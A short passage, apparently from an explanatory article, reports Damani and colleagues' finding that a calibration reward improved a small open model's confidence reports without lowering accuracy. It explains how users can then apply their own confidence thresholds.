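Damani and colleagues reported that this reward improved calibration without lowering accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. They used a small open model, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be on leading models. The reward never makes abstaining better than answering, since a well-calibrated answer earns p² on average. The model therefore still guesses, but it reports low confidence when it does. Each user can then choose a confidence threshold, so a doctor might ignore any answer below 95% while someone playing a quiz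 might accept one at 30%.
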